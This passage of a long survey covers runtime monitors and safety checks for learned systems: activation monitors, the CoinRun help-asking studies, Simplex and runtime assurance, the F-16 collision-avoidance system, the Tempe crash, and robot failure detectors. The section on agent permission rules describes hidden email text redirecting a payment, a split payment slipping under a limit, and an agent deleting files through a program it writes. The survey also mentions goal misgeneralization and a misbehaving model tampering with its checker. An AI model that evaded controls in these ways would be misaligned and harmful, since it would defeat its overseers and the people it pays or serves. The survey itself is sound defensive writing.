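The network divides each picture into 256 patches and represents each patch by 384 numbers. A single one of these numbers rarely has a clear meaning. Valentin and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to find 512 directions, which they call atoms, such that a weighted sum of just eight atoms comes close to the representation of any patch:

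$$z \approx x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots + x_{512}\, d_{512}, \quad \text{with at most eight } x_j \neq 0.$$

Here $z$ is the patch's representation, each $d_j$ is an atom, and $x_j$ is how strongly that atom is active. These sums captured more than 90% of the variance in the representations.

The atoms were then sorted into content and style. The pictures came from a flight simulator, Google Earth and two satellite map services, so they showed the same kind of scene in four visual styles. Atoms that were active about equally often in all four sources counted as content, such as those that respond to runway edges or threshold markings. Atoms that were active mostly in one or two sources counted as style, such as those that respond to a particular color palette. The dividing line was the median, so half of the atoms count as content by construction.

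A network that relies mostly on content atoms isn't necessarily accurate. When the first network located the runway, about 82% of its reliance fell on content atoms, and its median error was 1.9 pixels. A second network, which Valentin and colleagues trained from scratch, had a share of 80% but a median error of 3.2 pixels.

The monitor itself is a short formula. It notes which atoms are active in the parts of the picture the network attends to, and computes the probability that the network has what it needs:

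$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \le 0,\ \beta_j \ge 0.$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 if atom $j$ is active and 0 if not, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a trust score between 0 and 1. Since $b$ can't be positive and the weights can't be negative, the monitor defaults to distrust, and each active atom can only raise the score. A penalty on the weights during training pushed most of them to zero. In the example Valentin and colleagues highlight, about 34 of the 512 atoms kept nonzero weights, 78% of them content atoms, and the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96.

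That result depends on bad cases that are easy to detect. For the good cases, the researchers cut windows out of the pictures that contained the whole runway. For the bad ones, they cut windows that left out all four of its corners, which made the task impossible. The test shows that the monitor can detect whether a runway is there, but not whether it would detect that the network had put a visible corner five pixels off, which is the harder and more dangerous failure. Valentin and colleagues call their method out-of-model-scope detection, but they use the term for inputs that lack the needed features. Guérin and colleagues use it for any input the model gets wrong, which can include an image that activates all the right atoms.

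The monitor also learned from labelled examples of both kinds, which makes it closer to a probe than to an anomaly detector. Its alarms are easier to interpret, though, because it can list the missing runway features, whereas a large Mahalanobis distance shows only that something is unusual. The list is reliable only if the atoms were sorted correctly. If all four image sources show clear skies, for example, an atom that responds to clear sky will be wrongly classed as content.

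### Features the model never learned

Every monitor described so far in this section relies on the features that the model computes. If the model never learned to represent something, a monitor of its activations can't detect it. Li, Lu and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so the dogs' activations fell among those of cats.

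More training data helps less than one might hope. Li, Lu and colleagues also took networks trained on ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, and gave a linear classifier labelled activations from both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real monitor would have no labels for the unfamiliar images, but even with them the classifier couldn't cleanly separate the more difficult sets. The researchers treat the remaining error as the minimum for any monitor of those features, though a non-linear classifier might get somewhat below it.

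### The CoinRun experiment

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports what looks like the same blind spot in an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to run right, which always earned the full reward if it got there. In the test levels the coin was in a random place, and the agent would jump over it and keep running to the right-hand wall. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent is still competent but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

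Trinh and colleagues wanted to know whether a monitor could make the agent ask for help in time. When the monitor's score passed its threshold, a second agent, which had trained on the test levels, chose the move for that step. They ran each experiment on 1,000 levels and compared methods at equal rates of asking, since the cost of help varies from one application to another. The monitors used three kinds of signal:

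- The action distribution is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to its possible moves. Five versions of this monitor asked for help when the agent seemed unsure, for instance when even its most likely move had a low probability.
- The raw image went to an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns to map ordinary images close to a central point. An image that ends up far from that point counts as unusual.
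- The agent's internal representation, taken from the layer before its output, went to the same kind of detector.

All the thresholds came from the training levels. Every method got the agent to the coin more often than no help did. But the monitors on the action distribution mostly requested help when the agent had reached the far wall, and rarely when it met the coin on the way. The agent was confident while making its mistake and became unsure only when the level did not end.

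The anomaly detectors did better, clearly with the internal representation but only barely with raw images. Trinh and colleagues then tried asking for help at random steps, which did about as well as the anomaly detectors and significantly better than the action distribution. They suspect random requests did well because many came early, while the second agent could still steer toward the coin. The detector on the internal representation also triggered requests throughout the level, and they found no link between those requests and the coin. Its advantage over the action-based monitors may therefore have come from timing alone.

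To see how much better a monitor could do, the researchers trained two more directly on the test levels, one reading the game image and one reading the agent's activations. A real developer usually couldn't do this, because the test levels stand for situations that nobody has met yet. Both monitors far outperformed all the other methods, and even the second agent playing alone. They asked for help in these shares of steps:

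| What the monitor reads | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's activations | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The monitor that received the image learned to request help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The monitor that received the activations requested help less often when the coin was there than when it wasn't. It had learned to request help near ledges, which is a good strategy without information about the coin, because many coins lay on ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation contained no information about the coin. During training, the agent could earn its reward by running right, so it didn't need to track the coin.

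This explanation is convincing, but the evidence for it is indirect. A monitor that does well by watching for ledges may gain little from information about the coin, even if the activations contain it. The researchers also read only one late layer, and an earlier layer might contain information about the coin that the network later discards. Training a probe to find the coin in each layer would be a more direct test.

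The results also do not show that looking at the input is enough. The coin was clearly visible in the raw images, but the detector trained only on ordinary levels gained little from it. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin takes up too few pixels compared with the changing backgrounds and monsters. The images were valuable only to a monitor that had learned from the test levels that the coin mattered.

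### Later work on asking for help

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. An agent that had mastered its training tasks faced unfamiliar ones, and a monitor decided at each step whether the agent or an expert should act. Each step the expert took reduced the reward.

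Random requests again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, and no method came first in more than three of the 19. Danesh and colleagues also trained monitors under the test conditions, as in CoinRun, and those that received the raw observations did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those that received only the agent's activations or action probabilities. They take this to mean that an agent trained only to do a task without help doesn't develop easily readable signs of when it needs help. But they recommend using activations when the raw observations are complex to model and the agent's features are rich enough, conditions that may hold more often for large models than for small game-playing agents.

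This time, monitors based on the agent's confidence in its actions significantly outperformed Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector, in 10 of the 19 environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in CoinRun. Danesh and colleagues suggest that confidence is often enough when the new conditions affect the agent's behavior more than the look of its surroundings.

A builder can also tune a monitor before any expert is available. The builder trains a deliberately weaker copy of the agent on fewer tasks, then runs it on the training tasks with the original agent acting as the expert. In 14 of the 19 environments, the best results came from methods tuned this way. The builder does need a rough idea of how badly the agent will do under the new conditions, because the weaker copy has to perform about as badly.

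A monitor can also be trained on occasions when a robot needed help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains its monitor on 134 simulated runs through tunnel-like spaces with narrow passages, dead ends and uneven ground. The recordings include interventions in which an operator gave the robot a new point to head for after it had stopped making progress. A monitor trained on them can learn to recognize when that robot is in trouble, whether or not its surroundings are unusual. The drawback is that someone must first record the robot getting into trouble, which anomaly detection was supposed to make unnecessary.

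## What can a safety rule on actions catch?

Runtime assurance, an older method from control engineering, needs neither recordings of failures nor access to a model's activations. When an untrusted controller proposes an action, a simple checker checks whether the system could still reach a safe state afterwards. The action goes ahead if it could, and otherwise a trusted backup takes over.

### The Simplex architecture

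Lui Sha and his colleagues developed a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. Sha set out the reasoning in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) and explained it with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly, but can't prove it for a faster, more complicated one. They can still use the fast one. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks that the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct no matter who wrote the fast program or how well it works.

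Commands to a vehicle are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a particular steering command is the right one. Sha instead checks whether the simple controller could still stabilize the vehicle after the command, which is easier to determine. If it might not, the checker rejects the command. Otherwise the checker allows the command, even though it may not be the right one. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

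A system can be past saving before it has broken any rule. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it will. If the car is at distance $d$ from the wall, moves at speed $v$ and can brake at $a$, it is safe only if

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

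For more complicated systems, engineers often can't write down such a formula. The checker can then simulate the backup at every step:

1. It predicts the state of the system after the proposed action has run for one step.
2. From that state, it simulates what would happen if the backup took over.
3. It approves the action if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends somewhere the system can stay indefinitely, such as standing still. Otherwise the backup takes over now.

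Each approved action leaves a working escape route for the next step. If the checker rejects the next action, the system takes that route. As long as the predictions are accurate, this keeps the system safe whatever the untrusted controller proposes, so engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof each time they retrain a neural network.

Developers still have to verify the checker, so it should be simple. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, requires the most rigorous checks for any system whose failure could be catastrophic, and the FAA VAIL Project warns that the work of verification grows exponentially with complexity. The standards body ASTM published its first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft in 2017.

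### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the untrusted controller is a human pilot. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software uses navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The backup in the F-16 is a single maneuver that rolls the wings level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The software continually predicts the path this maneuver would take, and starts the maneuver when that path is about to come too close to the ground.

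In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then leveled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It did this without any information about whether the pilot was conscious.

Auto GCAS's developers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and one told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded that a recovery would not bother pilots if it started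 no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when it could still clear the ground. Starting this late leaves little room for error in the map or the prediction.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The company also cites Air Force statistics that attribute 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of these deaths, but this is a developer's estimate. A count of saves doesn't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, and deciding what counts as a save takes judgment. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves in another fighter, the F-22, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. In one of the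 disputed cases, the software only sounded a warning and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. Still, the record is unusually strong for a runtime monitor because it comes from real emergencies. The system was still in service in March 2026, when Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) showed a technician working on its components.

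### What the rule needs and what it can ignore

This kind of rule needs a definition of harm that a computer can measure. For Auto GCAS, harm means coming closer to the mapped ground than a set margin. A definition such as "flying recklessly" would be too vague to measure.

It also needs a model of how the system moves. If the aircraft is heavier or slower to roll than the model assumes, the predicted escape path will be wrong. Engineers can allow for some uncertainty by simulating a range of possible paths and requiring all of them to be safe, which makes the backup take over earlier.

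Finally, the backup has to work from wherever it takes over. A car can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its safe resting state might be flying in a circle. A backup can also be dangerous when it relies on bad information. If the navigation system fails, Auto GCAS could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the requirements forbid an automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed. Several backups can conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, so it might fly into a forbidden zone to avoid the ground.

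With these parts in place, the rule can work without checking whether an input is unusual or why a command is dangerous. If a self-driving car meets a truck with bright pink stripes, unlike anything in its training data, and slows down in good time, an input-novelty detector might raise an alarm, but a rule on braking distance would not. The rule also works the same way whether a dangerous command comes from a mistake, an attack or a deliberate choice, because the car's stopping distance doesn't depend on why it is going too fast. Statistical monitoring of a robot's movements, by contrast, looks for unusual movements and needs no definition of harm.

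A safety rule on actions can catch an unsafe action whatever its cause, but only if the checker and its sensors work. An attacker or a deliberately misbehaving model could interfere with either. Sha therefore requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple component. To meet this requirement, a software agent must at least be unable to edit its own permissions.

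### When the distance is wrong

A car is moving at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. Its brakes respond after 0.5 seconds and then slow it at 6 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 43 \text{ m}.$$

Now suppose there is an obstacle 40 m ahead but the sensors report 60 m. The rule compares 60 with 43 and, with no error in its logic, lets the car continue at full speed, although the car can no longer stop in time. Braking at once would have reduced the impact speed to about 6 m/s. If the readings stay 20 m too long, the same logic delays braking until the obstacle is 23 m away, and the car will hit it at more than 15 m/s.

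An engineer who knows that readings can be 20 m too long could subtract 20 m from each one. But when the sensors are accurate, the car would then brake a second earlier than it needs to and make more needless stops. Subtracting a margin also doesn't help if the sensors don't report the obstacle at all.

A rule on actions therefore depends on perception. If it gets its distances from the camera model whose errors it is supposed to catch, one error can make both fail. A separate radar makes this less likely, though the radar and camera can still fail together. Auto GCAS avoids much of the problem because the ground doesn't move and engineers can map it in advance. Other aircraft aren't on the map, so avoiding them takes a separate system.

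### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a log of how the car's software classified her and where it expected her to go:

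| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
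| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected her early enough. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it never detected that she was moving steadily across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The collision check was part of the driving software, not an independent safety system, but it had the same weakness as the braking rule above. For about four seconds it detected no conflict because the predicted paths were wrong.

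Based on the logged speeds, a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have let the car stop in time. It was about 48 m from where it hit her and needed about 42 m to stop, given that the software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and had to build up to this gradually. When the software recognized the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had only about 22 m left. Stopping would have taken at least 27 m, even at full permitted braking from the start.

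The response to the alarm also failed. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers, so the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to take over. It was then designed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision, not if it would only reduce its severity. At 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

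Failures outside the perception system also contributed to the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

The car also had a second check, Volvo's own emergency braking system, which used a separate radar and camera. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it may overstate how well the system would have done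 that night. However, when Thatcham Research, a British research organization, replicated the crash on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on. It also made its own software keep an object's history when the classification changed, and phased out the one-second delay.

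### Permission rules for software agents

Hobbs and colleagues list "sandboxing" among the many names for runtime assurance. In computing, a sandbox confines a program to certain files and network addresses. Permission rules similarly restrict an AI agent's commands and transactions. Before a command runs, ordinary code compares it with a list of what the agent may do, may do only with approval, and may never do. The usual backup is to hold the command and ask someone.

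The company with the payment agent might set two rules. The agent can pay only accounts in the company's records, and any payment above €5,000 needs a manager's approval. The four situations from the start would then turn out like this:

| Situation | What the rules do |
|---|---|
| Correct payment of a new supplier's Portuguese invoice | Hold it until someone adds the account |
| Last year's total paid on the usual electricity bill | Let it through |
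| Hidden text that redirects a payment to a stranger's account | Hold it |
| An €8,000 payment split into two of €4,000 | Let both through |

The rules work best against the hidden text because they compare one account number with a list, and nothing written in the email can change the result. Such rules suit acts that are easy to define and hard to undo, such as sending money to a stranger or deleting the company's main database. They apply whether the agent was confused, hijacked or dishonest.

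The Portuguese invoice sets off a false alarm because it introduces a new account, not because of its language or layout. Harmless novelty in an input triggers a rule on actions only when it changes the action. Once the company has added the supplier, the supplier's later invoices go through.

Whether a €400 payment for the electricity bill is right depends on what the bill says. A rule that checked the payment would therefore require reading the bill, with the same risk of misreading it. Similarly, an email that gives away a trade secret uses the same send command as one that thanks a customer. Even a rule that seems clear, such as one that blocks the delete command, won't stop an agent from writing a program that deletes the files, unless a sandbox also keeps that program away from them.

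Developers can hand these judgments to another model or to a person, but then they lose the guarantee. Anthropic's command classifier let some dangerous commands through, and the paid testers in the company's study let through far more. When a bank transfer waits for approval, its safety depends on the approver's judgment. It is even harder to judge whether a command still serves the user after an attack, because the attacker may have chosen a command that looks reasonable.

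The split payment exposes a different weakness, which is that harm can build up over steps that are each allowed. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar problem in self-driving cars. Existing checks mostly test whether the car will avoid collisions, stay on the road and be able to make its next maneuver. A command can pass all of these checks and still ruin the trip, for example by using too much of the remaining budget. The framework therefore also checks whether the car can still complete its route and stay out of restricted areas.

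For the payment agent, the equivalent is a running total. If the company required approval once payments to one supplier passed €5,000 in a month, the second €4,000 payment would need approval. US stock exchanges have a similar rule, which halts trading when a share index has fallen by a certain amount, regardless of the individual trades. A hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine can also limit the total dose per hour.

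Running totals bring back the problem of false alarms, since an honest supplier that bills weekly might exceed €5,000 every month. They also work only where harm can be added up, as with money or morphine. If an agent edits a safety report twenty times and weakens the warnings slightly each time, every edit may be within its permissions, and there is no obvious total to limit.

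## Do a robot's actions warn of failure better than its observations?

A rule on actions can keep a robot arm away from people, but nobody can write a rule that defines the right way to close a cardboard box. For jobs like this, engineers record successful runs and check whether new runs differ from them. They can compare camera images, the control model's activations or the planned movements. No signal has worked best in every study, partly because robots fail in different ways and partly because researchers changed different things to make them fail.

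### From overlapping plans to a failure score

The robots in these studies learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. Engineers call the model that controls such a robot a policy. Sentinel compares each of the policy's plans with the previous one over the period that both cover. In one test task, a plan covers 16 steps, or 3.2 seconds, and the robot plans again after 4 steps, so the last 12 steps of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 12 of the new one.

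A policy may be failing if its old plan has the robot's arm pushing a lid at a certain moment and its new plan has the arm pulling back at that same moment. Agia and colleagues reason that a policy can plan consistently only if it implicitly predicts how the scene will change. These predictions mostly hold in familiar situations, so successive plans agree.

Two plans can also differ for harmless reasons. A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and a policy that generates plans with some randomness may pick either side. Sentinel therefore samples a whole batch of plans each time, 32 for closing a box and 256 for tasks with more possible solutions, and compares the batches. One measure it uses is the maximum mean discrepancy,

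$$\hat D = \overline{s(a,a')} + \overline{s(b,b')} - 2\,\overline{s(a,b)},$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are plans from the old batch, $b$ and $b'$ are plans from the new one, and the bars are averages. The similarity $s$ is 1 for identical plans and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose every plan goes either left or right. If both batches are evenly split, all three averages are 0.5 and $\hat D$ is 0. If the old plans all go left and the new ones all go right, $\hat D$ is 2.

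Sentinel adds these distances up over the run:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\, \tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big), \qquad t = jk.$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps between plans, $\bar\pi_{ik}$ is the distribution of old plans over the overlapping steps, and $\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}$ is the distribution of new plans over the same steps. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful runs, with 50 such runs for each simulated task. Because the total accumulates, slight but constant jitter can raise an alarm even if no single disagreement is large.

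The successful runs used to set the threshold have to be the robot's own. When Agia and colleagues set it on the demonstrations, false alarms rose significantly, because the policy drifts into situations that the demonstrations don't contain. They also removed successful runs with jerky movements, so that jerkiness wouldn't count as normal. The time between plans also matters. In a pushing task, the score caught 95% of failures when the robot replanned every eight steps but only 61% when it replanned every two, probably because too little had changed between plans for them to diverge.

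### The box-closing test

In the main test, two simulated robots had to fold in the three lids of a box. Agia and colleagues trained the policy on 50 demonstrations, then changed the size and proportions of the box beyond anything in them. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% with changed ones. On the changed boxes, the monitors did as follows:

| What the monitor measures | Failures caught | Successes passed |
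|---|---|---|
| Distance from familiar scenes, as encoded by the policy | 100% | 0% |
| Distance from familiar scenes, as encoded by general image networks | 100% | 0% |
| Spread of the sampled plans | 28% | 100% |
| How well the policy identifies noise added to its plans | 100% | 94% |
| Consistency of successive plans | 99% | 93% |

The monitors that compared scenes used the Mahalanobis distance. They correctly identified the boxes as unfamiliar, but this didn't help predict which runs would fail. Consistency did help, and so did the noise-identification score, which also depends on the policy's planned actions. The test therefore supports monitoring what the policy does, but it doesn't show that consistency is a better measure than the noise-identification score.

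Agia and colleagues' scoring method may have made the scene monitors look worse than they are. They added up every monitor's score over the run, as Sentinel does. A box that is slightly too wide is too wide in every frame, so even a small excess adds up until it crosses the threshold. One of the general image networks took 15.5 seconds on average to raise its alarm in failed runs, which fits a slow build-up better than a clear warning. A scene monitor with a separate threshold for each moment might have avoided false alarms in some of the successful runs.

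### When the failure itself looks unfamiliar

The same study includes a task in which unfamiliar observations did track failure. A robot had to push a flat T-shaped block onto a target, and the researchers varied the block's size and proportions. Consistency was the best score, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed) above 90%. The distance from familiar scenes also did well. Agia and colleagues say only that unfamiliarity happened to correlate with failure here.

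This is plausibly because the camera also records the results of the robot's actions. In this task, the policy tended to fail by leaving the block on the target in the wrong orientation. The block rarely stays in that position in successful runs, so the failure produces an unfamiliar scene. But a changed box is unfamiliar from the first frame, whether or not the robot closes it. If this explanation is right, an observation monitor is most useful when the surroundings are familiar and something the robot has just done causes the problem.

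### Erratic and confident failures

Consistency can't reveal a robot that steadily does the wrong thing. In another simulated task, the robots had to hide a small box under a blanket. When the researchers moved the box to unfamiliar positions, the robots tended to let go of the blanket before reaching the box. Their plans stayed consistent throughout, and the consistency score caught only 12% of the failures. In a second set of box-closing runs, chosen to produce steady failures, it caught 65%. Across both tasks, it caught 44%.

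Agia and colleagues therefore separate erratic failures, in which the robot's plans keep changing, from progress failures, in which the robot may act consistently without advancing the task. To detect progress failures, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, which can answer written questions about pictures. The model receives frames from the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It generates and answers its own questions about the robot's movements, then assesses whether the robot is still making progress. Adding this model raised the share of failures caught from 44% to 93% and the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

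The judge needs video. When it received only the latest image in the box-closing task, every model the researchers tried flagged at least 93% of successful runs as failures. The judge is also slow. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, and the task lasted at most 24 seconds. That delay is more acceptable for a stuck robot than for one flailing near a person. Results also varied between models. In the blanket task, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged nearly all successes, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 84% of them. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

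On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, the consistency score caught eight of ten failures with one false alarm in ten successes. The video judge caught nine with no false alarms. Real images may be easier for the judge to interpret than simulated ones.

### Activations against actions on six real tasks

Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, are often too large to generate dozens of plans at every step. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents two scores that add only 1% to 2% to the running time, and tests them on π0.5, a VLA with 3.6 billion parameters, and X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion.

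Their action-consistency score compares the new plan with the one the robot was already following:

$$\hat s = \frac{1}{D\,(H-R)}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{v_d}\sum_{i=1}^{H-R}\left|a^{\text{old}}_{R+i,\,d}-a^{\text{new}}_{i,\,d}\right|$$

Each plan has $H$ steps, and the robot carries out $R$ of them before planning again. $D$ is 3, the number of directions in which the gripper can move, and $v_d$ is how far the new plan moves it in direction $d$ during the overlap. A disagreement of 1 cm counts as 0.1 if the gripper moves 10 cm and as 0.5 if it moves 2 cm, because slow movements usually need more precision. A minimum value for $v_d$ keeps the score from becoming very large when the robot is almost still. Each new score then makes up 10% of a moving average, so the effect of a single change of plan soon fades, whereas it remains in Sentinel's running total.

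The activation score uses the layer just before the output, which holds a separate set of numbers for each step of the plan. For each step, the monitor computes a Mahalanobis distance from the training data, and it uses the largest distance as the score. These VLAs begin each plan from random noise, which would make the activations vary even if the scene stayed the same. Seligmann and colleagues therefore compute the activations from one fixed sample of noise.

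They ran each VLA on six tasks with a real arm, in both ordinary setups and altered ones, such as those with unfamiliar positions, colors or extra objects. The results below are areas under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that come from failed runs, and the area is the average precision across all detection rates. A perfect monitor scores 1.0, and guessing scores about the share of runs that failed, which ranged from 28% to 79%.

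| Task | X-VLA: actions | X-VLA: activations | π0.5: actions | π0.5: activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two small blocks | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Put blocks in a drawer | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Put one cup inside another | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Move things in a toy kitchen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Stack two T-shaped objects | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Put the named cup in a mixer | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

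Actions gave the better signal in seven of the twelve comparisons and activations in three, with two ties. The drawer task was the only one where activations gave the better signal with both models. Seligmann and colleagues report that consistency worked well when the robot made rapid, jerky movements. The activation score tended to do better when the robot kept retrying a failed movement, which it can do with smooth plans, or fell back on default movements that didn't suit the scene.

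At similar accuracy, the activation score usually warned earlier because it needs no smoothing. Both scores can miss a robot that stops smoothly or does the wrong task. For example, if the instruction names the lilac cup and the robot smoothly puts the yellow one in the mixer, its plans may be consistent with one another and its activations may look normal.

### A learned density over observations

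*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case for watching observations. The paper, which introduced a system called FAIL-Detect, compared many candidate scores, including Sentinel's consistency score, in a framework that needs only successful runs. According to Seligmann and colleagues' summary, the best candidate was a learned density over observation embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network produces to encode what the robot observes.

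To build it, the engineer trains a network to transform random noise from a bell curve into the embeddings of successful runs. The monitor then runs this transformation backward on the current embedding to find the noise it would have come from. Familiar embeddings should land near the center of the bell curve and unfamiliar ones farther out, so the distance from the center is the failure score. This score can capture more complicated patterns than a Mahalanobis distance, which treats all familiar cases as one cloud. The normal states of a robot that reaches, grasps and lifts look more like a path, and a state between two points on that path may fall inside the cloud but never occur in a good run.

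FAIL-Detect's scores averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation. A monitor could reach that figure by catching 76% of failures and flagging 24% of successes, so there is a lot of room for improvement. Still, the result contradicts any general claim that observations are a poor guide to failure. FAIL-Detect also lets the threshold vary over the run for its learned scores, while Sentinel's score kept a constant threshold, as originally specified. A varying threshold lets the monitor check whether a scene is normal for that stage of the task, since an empty gripper is normal two seconds into a run but suspicious after ten.

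The choice of density model matters less when the features are good. Seligmann and colleagues applied FAIL-Detect's method to their own last-layer activations, and it did about as well on average as the Mahalanobis distance, but took 183 minutes to prepare instead of 70.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, which combines both kinds of signal. For observations, it trains one network to copy the outputs of a second, random network on familiar embeddings. The copy is less accurate on embeddings unlike those used in training, so a large mismatch indicates an unfamiliar observation. FIPER looks for a series of unfamiliar observations rather than a single one. For actions, it measures how much the sampled plans vary at each moment.

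Römer and colleagues also point out that Sentinel's score tends to rise when a policy settles on one of several good plans. In the left-or-right example, if half of the old plans go left and all of the new ones go right, the distance is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, even though the robot has only chosen between two good plans. FIPER's measure of spread allows for cases where several plans are reasonable.

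### What internal features add

A robot's movements show whether it is hesitating, but its activations may also reveal how far it has got. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe to estimate from π0.5's activations how much of the task remains. The labels come free with successful runs: if a run lasts $T$ seconds, the share remaining at time $t$ is $1 - t/T$. The failure score is the probe's estimate minus the share that should remain,

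$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right),$$

where $\hat\zeta_t$ is the estimate and $\mu$ is the average length of a successful run. Suppose successful runs take 20 seconds on average. After 15 seconds a quarter of the task should remain, so if the probe's estimate is 60%, the score is 0.35. A robot can fall behind like this while moving smoothly, so the probe may catch confident failures that a consistency score would miss.

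Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the probe with monitors of all three kinds on π0.5. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing failing moments from sound ones. "New tasks" are those absent from the monitor's training data.

| Monitor | What it reads | Simulation, known tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect density | Images | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
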